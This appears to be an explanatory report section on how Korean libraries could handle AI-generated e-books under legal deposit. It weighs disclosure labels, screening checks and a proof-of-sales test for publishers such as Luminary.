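Lee Byung-hoon, a sociologist at Chung-Ang University, favours requiring publishers to disclose how much AI they used, King of Computer Media reports. The Asia Business Daily says libraries will need standards for how far people planned, edited and checked a book. One objection is that nobody can measure the human and AI contributions from the finished text. Detectors can miss AI text, and a publisher can invent an editor or a set of drafts. Hours spent editing are also a poor measure, because a specialist may quickly correct errors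 that an amateur would miss even with far more time.

The objection is right about measurement, but a library can often manage without it. It can check things that tend to go with neglect:

| Check | What it catches | How a mass producer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 pages | Very short books | Generate more pages |
| No repetition or recycled material | Crude AI text | Use a better model |
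| Number of ISBNs | Very prolific publishers | Register several companies |
| A named person responsible for the facts | Anonymous editorial teams | Invent or hire a name |
| At least 20 sales | Books that nobody wants | Buy the copies itself |

The first two checks worked on Luminary's books from 2025 but will probably become less effective as models improve. Counting ISBNs only helps the library choose which publishers to examine, since large, respectable publishers also release many titles.

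Proof of sales seems the most promising condition for payment. If shops kept 30% of the price, a publisher that faked 20 sales of a 10,000-won e-book would lose 60,000 won to collect 10,000. The library now uses this test only when a price is in doubt, so extending it to every e-book might require a change in the law. Some scholarly books would fail the test, but the library could still preserve them, and each publisher would lose only the price of one copy. Luminary's suggestion of abolishing e-book deposit is much more drastic. Kim Tae-gyun, who owns the science publisher Cocoon Books, told The Korea Times that the payments may look small but that losing the system could damage the industry's finances.

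Labels are harder, because readers want to know about the human work. A percentage would mean little, since a publisher could call a book "40% AI" on almost any basis. Requiring publishers to state which jobs a person did, and who that person was, would be more useful. Some would lie, but a company of Luminary's size would struggle to do so convincingly, since nobody would believe a claim that one full-time editor had checked every fact in a year's books.
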